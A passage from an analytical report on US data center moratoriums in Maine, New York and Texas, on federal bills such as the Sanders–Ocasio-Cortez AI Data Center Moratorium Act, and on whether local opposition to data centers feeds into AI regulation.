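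Mills also signed a separate law that bars data centers from some business incentives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. Representative Melanie Sachs, who sponsored the moratorium and chairs the committee on energy, utilities and technology, called the veto "simply wrong" and warned of its consequences for ratepayers, the grid and the environment. Sachs and Mills disagreed about one project and how much risk the state could accept, and neither based her argument on how companies develop AI.

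### New York's order and the bill behind it

In May 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul said a "flat-out moratorium" was not under discussion. By July she had ordered one, and she was soon campaigning on it (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). An August poll by Siena University found that voters supported the pause by two to one.

The order is narrower than the word "moratorium" suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that the state's environmental department must set aside certain permit applications that were incomplete on July 14. The order doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs only local approval can go ahead. It exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

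The research exemption shows that the order has little to do with AI itself. A university could build a 60 MW supercomputer to train AI models, but a company would have to wait to build a 60 MW data center to store bank records.

The pause lasts until the state completes a study of data centers' effects on energy, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. Governor Hochul's press release gave a limit of one year, but the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) pointed out that the order sets no deadline. By February 12, 2027, regulators must also publish a proposal for connecting very large customers to the grid. Hochul plans to seek legislation that year on tax incentives and on who pays for grid equipment.

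The legislature had already passed its own, stricter bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would also cover smaller projects and require data centers to produce their own energy, part of it renewable. In the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, said that "Big Tech has benefited from under-regulation." Her language could apply equally well to AI law, though she was complaining about companies writing their own rules for data center development.

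The bill passed 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Those totals would be just enough to override a veto if nobody changed their vote, though New York legislators rarely attempt an override. Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reported that Gonzalez supports the executive order as a faster first step.

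### The Texas audit

The Texas pause concerns grid capacity. In an August 3 letter, Governor Greg Abbott (2026) wrote that companies had asked to connect about 474,000 MW to the state's main grid, more than five times its record peak demand, and that data centers made up about 90% of the new requests. Abbott told the utility commission and the grid operator to audit every data center seeking a connection before letting any more proceed. Some companies had failed to complete a required survey on water and power use.

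The grid operator, ERCOT (2026), responded by withholding permission to switch on data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Other large power users, such as factories, can still connect. Seventeen projects had finished every other step and were due to start by the end of 2026. Together, at full size, they would draw 6,608 MW, more than all of Virginia's data centers used in 2024. About 300 large data centers could face delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), but many others are not covered.

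Each developer has to report its owners, tax breaks, power supply, water use, cooling system and effects on neighbors. Regulators could use the ownership information to learn who is behind a project with an unfamiliar name. Developers don't have to report what the computers will do. The pause also covers cryptocurrency mines, which don't run AI models.

Texas counties have little power over development, which helps explain why opponents turned to the state. Hill County adopted a moratorium but rescinded it after developers sued, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. Angelina County's top elected official told residents to contact state legislators because the county had no authority to stop development.

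Abbott was also in a close race for reelection. E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* cited a poll that put him one point ahead of Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who said the pause "could be for one day." Hinojosa will take office as governor in January 2027. The utility commission is due to discuss the audit on December 17, so Abbott's appointees will probably receive the results and Hinojosa will have to decide what to do about them.

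### Which came first

The table lists each state's actions on data centers and one notable AI measure. Several of these states have passed other AI laws.

| State | Sign of local opposition | State action on data centers | Measure on AI itself | Party control when the AI measure passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 63% of voters would not want one nearby after the pause | Executive order, July 2026 | RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Democratic |
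| California | 47% opposed | Law on studying costs to other electricity customers, October 2025 | SB 53, signed September 2025 | Democratic |
| Texas | Few county bans, but counties have little power to adopt them | Law on connecting very large power users, June 2025; pause, August 2026 | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed June 2025 | Republican |
| Virginia | 35% comfortable with a new one, down from 69% in 2023 | Separate electricity rates, November 2025; power tax, 2026 | High-risk AI bill, vetoed March 2025 | Democratic legislature, Republican governor |
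| Maine | 72% opposed | Moratorium bill, vetoed April 2026 | Law requiring businesses to disclose chatbots, June 2025 | Democratic |
| Ohio | 21 of 47 local ballot measures in November 2026 | Large-load tariff for AEP Ohio, July 2025 | Requirement that schools adopt AI policies, June 2025 | Republican |
| Michigan | 12 county bans | New tax exemption, January 2025 | Law requiring political ads to disclose AI, November 2023 | Democratic |
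| Georgia | 47% opposed | Suspension of tax exemption, vetoed 2024 | Law covering faked sexual images, 2020 | Republican |

California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover companies that develop the most capable models. The RAISE Act requires developers to plan for serious risks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). California gives developers 15 days to report, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

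The Texas act bans building or using AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Virginia's bill would have required safeguards against discrimination when companies used AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The measures listed for the other four states deal with particular uses of AI.

In every state but Michigan, the AI measure came before the data center restriction or within weeks of it. Michigan's AI law preceded the county bans there. Data Center Watch counted more blocked or delayed projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. California, New York and Texas had already enacted their AI laws by then, so the surge in local opposition can't have caused those laws.

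New York weakened its AI law during the surge. Hochul had signed the RAISE Act on the condition that legislators would amend it. The amendments, which take effect on January 1, 2027, bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Because Hochul and the legislature had agreed on the amendments in December 2025, they don't show how legislators responded to the disputes of 2026. Hochul preferred a narrower measure than the legislature did on both AI and data centers.

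Virginia is the best candidate for an effect in the expected direction. Its data center disputes turned bitter earlier than those in other states, and Prince William County approved the Digital Gateway more than a year before the legislature passed the AI bill. But legislatures in states with much less conflict were considering similar bills at the time, so Virginia's bill may have had nothing to do with data centers.

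### Who sponsored the bills

The main AI laws and the main data center restrictions generally had different sponsors. In New York, Gonzalez and Assemblymember Didi Barrett, who chairs the Energy Committee, sponsored the moratorium bill. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* also lists Gounardes as the sponsor of the amendments. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione wrote the AI act, and Senator Phil King was the lead author of the law on large power users.

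Some legislators worked on both subjects. Gonzalez, who chairs the New York Senate's technology committee, sponsored a law on how state agencies use automated decision-making, which Hochul signed in December 2024, 18 months before the moratorium bill passed. In California, Senator Steve Padilla sponsored both the 2025 law on data center costs and a law on companion chatbots the same year, though a different senator, Scott Wiener, sponsored SB 53.

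Neither example shows a legislator turning to AI regulation because of a data center dispute. Gonzalez wrote AI rules first, and Padilla's two bills moved through the legislature together. Legislators who distrust large technology companies, or who sit on technology committees, might well take up both subjects without one leading to the other.

Virginia again comes closest to showing a local link between data center disputes and AI legislation. Delegate Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored the AI bill, represents Manassas, a few miles from the Digital Gateway site. Delegate Josh Thomas, from the neighboring Gainesville area, sponsored a 2025 bill that would have required studies of how new data centers affected nearby homes and natural resources. Maldonado's constituents had seen one of the country's fiercest data center disputes, but many people in Northern Virginia also work in technology,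 which could equally explain her interest in AI.

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed both bills, arguing in part that the AI bill would discourage new jobs and business investment. His reasoning resembles the economic dependence argument, since Virginia has more data centers than any other state. But a governor who generally opposed business regulation would have vetoed the AI bill even in a state without data centers.

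### What eight states can show

The table is useful for dates but much less useful for deciding whether opposition to data centers leads to AI regulation, partly because the state polls and counts of local bans are not comparable across states. The eight states are also not a random sample, since each was included because something notable happened there.

Party control could explain much of the pattern. California and Georgia had the same level of opposition in state polls, but California, where Democrats hold power, passed the broader AI law. Party doesn't explain everything, because Maine's Democrats passed a narrower AI law than California's even though Maine's public was more hostile. State capacity and industry presence may also matter, since California and New York have larger legislative staffs to write complicated bills and more AI companies to regulate.

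Even a perfect match with party control would be weak evidence. Two of the eight measures, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, cover developers of the most capable models, and both are among the four from states that Democrats fully controlled at the time. If those two laws had landed in two of the eight states at random, the chance that both would be in the Democratic group is:

(4/8) × (3/7) ≈ 21%

A similar match with local opposition to data centers would be no more convincing. Researchers could learn more by tracking all 50 states over several years. They could check whether each state introduced more AI bills after its data center disputes intensified, and compare that change with the change in other states controlled by the same party.

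### Whether a pause replaces AI regulation or leads to it

A moratorium could make AI laws less likely by satisfying voters who are angry at technology companies. It is easy to understand and takes effect quickly, whereas few voters would notice a rule on reporting safety incidents. A governor who has paused construction can claim to have stood up to the industry without regulating its products. Legislators also have limited time for AI laws. New York's sessions run from January to June, and Hochul wants to spend part of the 2027 session on data center taxes and grid costs.

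Some companies seem willing to accept a limited pause. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told Campbell that it supported Hochul's order over the legislature's stricter bill. This is consistent with the industry seeing the order as a small concession that would relieve public pressure. But it doesn't show that companies received a pause in place of AI regulation, because the group was choosing between two data center measures and New York already had an AI law.

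The opposite argument is that a moratorium builds support for AI laws. Legislators who vote to restrict data centers may find that voters reward them for opposing large technology companies, and they may be less afraid to do it again. More than 60 memos of support accompanied New York's bill, and some of the groups behind them could later lobby for AI rules. A temporary pause also forces legislators to return to the subject when it ends, and it gives them bargaining power because companies that want to build may accept conditions they would otherwise resist.

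So far, the official follow-up to these measures has covered only electricity, water and local effects. New York's study, the Texas audit and the council Maine's legislature proposed would all produce reports, but none is set up to make recommendations on testing AI models. Officials who spend a year studying power demand will probably propose rules about it, so an AI bill would need its own sponsors and evidence.

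New York's voting record also suggests that AI regulation there did not depend on the data center campaign. The state Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1 in June 2025, a year before it passed the moratorium bill by 44 to 16. Some Republicans who would not pause construction were evidently willing to regulate AI developers. The governor was the main obstacle to a stronger AI law, so more legislative votes would have mattered only if members had been prepared to override a veto.

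A moratorium campaign could matter more in a state where AI bills fail narrowly or a governor blocks them. The 2027 legislative sessions will be a better test than the 2025 sessions, because legislators will have been through the disputes and elections of 2026. If moratoriums replace AI regulation, legislators who voted for one should sponsor fewer AI bills than their earlier records would predict. If moratoriums build support for AI regulation, legislators from districts with data center disputes should start backing AI bills they previously opposed or ignored, and should do so more often than members of the same party from districts with fewer disputes.

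## From local campaigns to national AI policy

Politicians and national organizations can connect data centers with AI regulation even if few residents do. A bill introduced in Congress in March 2026 would stop construction of AI data centers until Congress regulates AI. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group and probably the first national organization to call for a moratorium, now also campaigns against the most advanced AI. Neither effort has produced a law. Congress has made more progress on data centers' electricity costs, an issue on which the industry and the White House have also offered concessions.

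### A construction ban that only an AI law can end

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the bill on March 25. The text from Sanders's Senate office, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with 16 findings, nearly all of them quotations from technology executives and scientists. Ten describe the dangers or the scale of AI, and six list calls for regulation or a pause. In one, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gives AI a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. The most common danger is unemployment, which comes up in six of the first ten findings. Only one finding concerns a data center, a huge one Meta is building in Louisiana, and none mentions water, noise or household electricity bills.

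The ban would cover any data center that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover any site that can draw more than 20 MW and either can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. These physical tests would cover most large sites built for AI chips, so a developer could not avoid the ban by hiding its tenant. They might also cover supercomputers used for other work, such as weather forecasting.

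The bill would stop construction already under way and upgrades to existing data centers. Companies could keep using the computers they have, but the bill does not define "upgrading," so it's unclear whether they could replace old servers with faster ones.

Congress could end the ban only by passing one or more laws that meet all of the conditions below and expressly lift it.

| What the new laws must ensure | Kind of rule |
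|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release | AI regulation |
| Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares the wealth AI companies create | Economic policy |
| New data centers don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment | Data center rules |
| Affected communities can approve or reject a data center | Data center rules |
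| Data centers receive no government subsidy and create union jobs | Data center rules |

Federal approval before release would go much further than California's transparency law. The bill also ties its supporters' interests together, because neither a law protecting towns and electricity customers nor a strict law on AI models would end the ban by itself.

The ban has no end date, and the condition on jobs could keep it in place for a long time because no one knows how to guarantee that AI won't displace workers. A later Congress could still repeal the ban before the conditions are met.

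While it lasted, the Energy Department would report every three months on each AI data center. The bill lists 11 subjects for these reports, including water, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and agreements with governments. Residents who complain about secrecy would get much of the information they want. None of the subjects covers what the AI models can do or how companies test them.

### What the sponsors told the public

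The sponsors' announcement gave local complaints more attention than the findings had. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, Ocasio-Cortez mentioned rising electric bills alongside sexual deepfakes and government surveillance. Sanders objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that would reshape the economy and democracy. Both also referred to the danger to humanity, presenting catastrophic risk together with problems that voters already recognized.

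The announcement also noted that more than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums. These moratoriums are evidence of support for the bill's method of stopping construction, but not for its AI provisions, such as federal approval of chatbots.

Environmental groups called for a national moratorium on new data centers before any member of Congress did. Senator Bernie Sanders was the first lawmaker to back it, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news report on his Senate office's website. He wrote in February that people had considered the idea "radical, fringe and Luddite" only a few months earlier. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez then added AI regulation to a demand that the groups had made mainly for other reasons.

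### How Food & Water Watch took up advanced AI

Food & Water Watch is the clearest case of a group that began with local harms and later took up AI oversight. It had long campaigned against fracking and for clean water. When it first called for a national moratorium on new data centers in October 2025, it based its case on water, energy and household costs (*Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers*).

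| Date | Demand | Concerns about AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | National moratorium on large new data centers | AI's unregulated growth, as a cause of construction |
| December 2025 | National moratorium, with more than 230 groups | Job losses, at the end of a list of harms |
| March 2026 | National moratorium | Job losses, social instability, corporate consolidation |
| June 2026 | Moratorium on hyperscale data centers, with more than 520 groups | Job losses, social instability, economic concentration |
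| By mid-September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Human extinction |
| November 2026 | "Brakes" on advanced AI | Threats to the economy, democracy and the planet |

The change was gradual until the fall. Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) emphasized energy, water and utility costs, but the letter it announced also warned about jobs. In its March report, Food & Water Watch (2026) added that AI threatened society as well as the environment and argued that the industry needed "a clear regulatory framework."

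By September, Food & Water Watch was asking people to write to Congress about a different bill. Its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* supports a proposal by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. As the group describes it, the bill would ban AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance or could take power from humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and started reviewing models. These rules would apply to AI itself, regardless of where the computers were.

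The group's model letter to Congress makes the connection through the companies, describing the people racing to develop AI as "the exact same people" who ruin communities with data centers and try to stop laws on AI. This is generalization, but by a national organization rather than a neighbor who has been through a zoning dispute. On November 13, *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) named Anthropic as an example of the companies whose progress it considered a threat.

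Local disputes may not have caused the change. The model letter cites an Anthropic safety researcher who had warned the week before that the chance of AI destroying humanity was above 10%, which suggests the group was responding to news about AI. The group was also following Sanders, whose bill it had supported in the spring, so the cue mechanism explains the timing at least as well as spillover does.

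Food & Water Watch's partners did not obviously make the same move. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) includes statements from the group and seven other organizations that were launching or supporting a national coalition. The organizations discuss pollution, water, bills, subsidies and community control, and none asks for rules on how companies develop or test AI models. The number of groups that signed the letters to Congress more than doubled in six months, but the demand they signed was about data centers.

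The group has also continued its original campaign. NJTODAY.NEWS's *More than 160 groups urge Congress to keep AI data centers off federal lands* (2026) describes a coalition the group led in November to seek a ban on AI data centers on federal land, where local zoning boards usually have little say.

### The case for an alliance

People who want AI regulation disagree about whether to join the campaign against data centers. Supporters of joining point out that the country has more than 800 local opposition groups, while few AI safety organizations could fill a county hearing room. An alliance would bring the case for AI regulation to people who already attend meetings and call their representatives. But it would achieve much less if those people cared only about data centers, and in most of the siting disputes that reporters have covered closely, the opponents never asked for AI rules.

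A second reason is that a town that can stop a data center has leverage over AI companies, which need land, power and permits and lose money with each delay. Companies have already responded by promising to pay for grid equipment and, in Microsoft's case, by giving up local tax breaks. But these concessions all concern data centers. A county board can ask a developer for a quieter cooling system, but it usually has no authority to demand AI safety tests.

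Data centers also give the public a way to engage with AI policy. Rezoning land for a data center requires a public hearing, but companies release AI models without one. Truthout's *As towns and cities fight off data centers calls grow for a national moratorium* quotes Jim Walsh, Food & Water Watch's policy director, who attributes the movement to communities' recognition that a few wealthy companies are using shared resources while passing on the risks. Someone who reaches that conclusion about electricity might also apply it to AI models. Surveys and meeting records have not settled whether people do so.

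One suggestion is to add AI clauses to local measures. For example, a county's data center ban could also bar companies from releasing untested AI models there. The county probably couldn't enforce the clause, but a campaign over it would make voters think about what an untested model is. However, a company could sue over the clause and delay or overturn the data center restrictions residents originally wanted.

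### Whether stopping construction slows AI

Opponents of an alliance argue that local bans mostly move data centers elsewhere. The AI Now Institute, which supports both kinds of regulation, accepts much of this. It notes in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that developers have responded to local opposition by choosing nearby districts with weaker protections. One project moved from Memphis across the state line, but people in Memphis still breathed the same air. The institute proposes a temporary national moratorium, which would leave developers no easier district to move to.

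If the United States restricted data center construction, companies could still build abroad. A resident who opposes a local data center because of noise would consider that a success, but someone worried about dangerous AI would have gained little and might be worse off if the new location had weaker laws. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill tries to prevent such moves by banning exports of AI chips and related hardware to countries without comparable laws. Few if any countries would qualify at first, since even the United States has no such law yet. The ban would not stop other countries from using chips they already have or make themselves.

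Another objection is that a construction ban leaves existing computers running. Companies could train better models on them by improving their software. Suppose that, in a normal year, computing power grows by a factor of *g* and software improvements multiply what each computer can do by a factor of *s*. If every doubling of the combined total counts as an equal amount of progress, a year without new computers would still bring this share of a normal year's progress:

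ln *s* / (ln *g* + ln *s*)

If, for illustration, *g* and *s* are both 3, the share is one half, so a one-year ban would delay AI by about six months. The delay might be longer because researchers need computers to test new software, and because the federal bill also stops upgrades. It might be shorter if companies saved their money, ordered chips and power equipment in advance, and built quickly once the ban ended. That rush could also bring a sudden jump in what AI can do, with little time to check whether the new models were safe.

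Supporters of a moratorium reply that even a few months could be useful if governments spent them writing rules. The bill makes this more likely by tying the end of the ban to AI legislation, which most state moratoriums do not do.

### Water claims and credibility

Some advocates of AI safety don't want their cause associated with arguments they consider weak, particularly about water. Food & Water Watch estimates that AI data centers could use 720 billion gallons of water a year for cooling by 2028, enough for the indoor needs of 18.5 million households. That is about 2 billion gallons a day, or less than 1% of the roughly 320 billion gallons the United States takes from rivers, lakes and aquifers each day. Much of the water taken nationally returns to its source, so data centers' share of the water used up would be higher, but still small compared with farming's.

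The same organization's electricity estimate gives a stronger reason for national concern. The organization expects use to reach 300 terawatt-hours a year by 2028, equal to about 7% of the electricity Americans use now.

Data centers can cause serious local water problems even if they use a small share of the nation's water. In a desert county, a data center may compete with homes for a limited supply, and opponents in Tucson had good reason to ask where the water would come from. Advocates of AI rules could work with them on secrecy or public control without repeating claims about national water use. This might be hard in practice, because a legislator who finds one exaggerated claim in a coalition's letter may discount the rest.

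### Partisanship, short memories and concentrated power

AI regulation currently has support in both parties, but some advocates fear that a data center moratorium led by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would make regulation look like a left-wing cause. Republicans who might accept safety testing could then oppose it as disguised environmentalism. New York's main AI law won more votes in the state Senate than its data center moratorium did, which gives this worry some support. A bill combining the two might have won fewer votes than the AI law did alone.

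Opposition to data centers also comes from the right. Most Republican voters in the November exit poll opposed a data center in their community, and a Republican governor ordered the pause in Texas. Local opposition might therefore introduce AI regulation to conservatives who would never join a campaign led by Sanders. The partisan risk comes more from who leads the alliance and what the bill contains than from data centers themselves.

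An alliance could also dissolve after its first success. If a developer withdraws or a utility agrees to protect households, many opponents have what they wanted and may stop attending meetings before anyone writes an AI law. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill guards against this because data center rules alone would not lift its ban. Local groups have also stayed active longer than this argument implies. In Virginia and Arizona they went on to new campaigns, though mostly about data centers or other local issues.

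Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist who had no part in writing the bill, fear instead that attention to the buildings will distract people from the concentration of power in the companies that own them. A company that ran every data center on clean electricity, recycled the water and paid full taxes would have just as much control over what its AI models do and who can use them. Satisfying the neighbors might even strengthen the company by removing a source of public anger.

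Senator Sanders would probably answer that data centers are where the public can confront that power. In the message about oligarchs, concentrated power is the main complaint, and opposing a data center is a way to resist it. But once a campaign lowers bills or gets a project moved, its leaders have to persuade people that concentrated power is still a problem.

### What the industry is offering

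The industry's largest new campaign tries to settle the data center dispute on the industry's terms. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the American Infrastructure Alliance launched in September. Its backers include OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone, the Japanese investor SoftBank and QTS, a data center company that Blackstone owns and one of the two companies behind the failed Digital Gateway in Virginia. The group plans initial campaigns in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina.

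It wants to work with state and local officials in 2027 on data center standards that it hopes will head off moratoriums. According to Nichols, its own poll in Ohio found that 67% of respondents viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably. The numbers reversed when data centers promised to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. Residents may be less receptive to real promises than respondents were to these hypothetical ones, if they remember companies breaking earlier promises.

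Five construction unions have joined, including those of electrical workers, plumbers and ironworkers. Their members earn wages building data centers, so these unions represent workers who depend on the projects for income. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill also promises union jobs, but only after the ban ends, and an electrician with work this year has little reason to give it up for a later job. In their statements, the union leaders defend construction but don't oppose rules on AI models. A union could support both construction and such rules, particularly if its members worried about automation.

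Other groups also advocate for data centers. In August, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026) reported on one campaign. In November, *Data Centers Work* (Everett, 2026) described another national nonprofit that presented Alabama's data center law and Meta's Montgomery campus as models for other states.

Standards on noise and electricity may be worth the cost to an AI company, because they make construction more predictable and don't restrict its models. If the American Infrastructure Alliance succeeds, states could adopt many new data center rules in 2027 without regulating AI any more strictly.

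### The White House case and federal preemption

The White House supports rapid data center construction. WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan as Congress mulls regulations* describes a policy meant to use AI to grow the economy and keep the United States ahead of China. On this view, more data centers let American companies train and run better models, and delays give Chinese companies time to catch up. The administration also wants fewer state AI laws. Like Sanders, it connects data centers with AI regulation, but it draws the opposite conclusion.

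The Trump administration has been more willing to compromise on electricity bills than on AI laws. By September, more than 300 utilities, technology companies and others had signed its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Food & Water Watch's *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026) had called the pledge "wholly inadequate" on the day the first companies signed. On state AI laws, the administration pushed back even against Republican legislators. Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and White House advisers considered the laws a burden on innovation.

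The administration's preemption proposals make an exception for data center siting. In December 2025, Trump ordered advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but not state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general changes to permitting. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework also left zoning for AI infrastructure to state and local governments.

Under such a law, a county could still reject a data center, but its state might lose the power to require safety reports from the company that wanted to build it. Residents who distrusted an AI company could respond only through zoning, taxes and electricity rates. More of them might then oppose data centers as a substitute for the AI laws their states could no longer pass. The exception for permitting also matters because a federal law that shortened environmental reviews could weaken local opponents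 without changing the zoning code.

Members of Congress have also proposed preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft's effect on host communities would depend on how the final text defined a state AI law. A narrow definition would probably exclude zoning ordinances, which regulate land, but it might cover a state law that set conditions for data centers based on the AI models they ran.

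Republicans disagree about how far AI regulation should go. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wanted to ban AI chatbots for minors after a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive products, while Representative Kat Cammack of Florida thought the verdict mattered less. Their disagreement was about children and didn't involve data centers.

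### Federal bills in December 2026

| Proposal | Main subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Construction ban tied to AI regulation | Introduced in both chambers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI models | Introduced in both chambers; sponsors still promoting it on December 1 |
| Obernolte and Trahan draft | AI models and preemption of state laws | Draft released in June |
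| Ratepayer bill | Data centers' electricity costs | Passed the House 417 to 3 on September 16 |
| Senate permitting bill | Faster permits | Opponents urging the House to reject it on November 18 |

The ratepayer bill got its lopsided vote partly because it requires so little. States would have to consider, but not adopt, standards under which data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican in a close race, introduced it with Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat also at risk of losing her seat. Roll Call reported that the steel industry dropped its objections after a committee narrowed the bill to cover only computing facilities.

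Senator Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, said the bill would do nothing meaningful about rising costs. He has proposed making large customers pay for the grid equipment they need. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, saw the bill mainly as a sign of support for what states were already doing.

Anger about data centers had produced a House vote on data centers, but AI bills moved more slowly during the same weeks. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that nobody expected a vote on AI regulation soon. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but were likely to move slowly. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) described the electricity measure as the only action Congress could plausibly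 take before the election and called it "relatively toothless."

The permitting bill, by contrast, is meant to speed up construction. In *Schumer Must Step Down After Pushing Pro-Data Center Permitting Bill* (Gladstone, 2026), Food & Water Watch demanded that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, resign for supporting it. Democrats who campaigned against data centers can evidently have leaders who want faster permitting.

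Bills that haven't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Representative Frank Pallone, who would normally become chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a national data center moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's *Congress: Sponsor the AI Data Center Moratorium Act!*. However, President Trump could veto a moratorium, and Democrats are divided over AI. Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* described one group seeking compromise with Republicans and another seeking sweeping rules, both encouraged by public worry about jobs, communities and the environment.

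The argument over AI legislation has also moved beyond data centers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. Safety experts warned that his proposal would still allow dangerous progress, and Casar and Sanders kept pressing for their ban on superintelligence. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the new Congress could pass a federal AI standard but that state laws will still differ.
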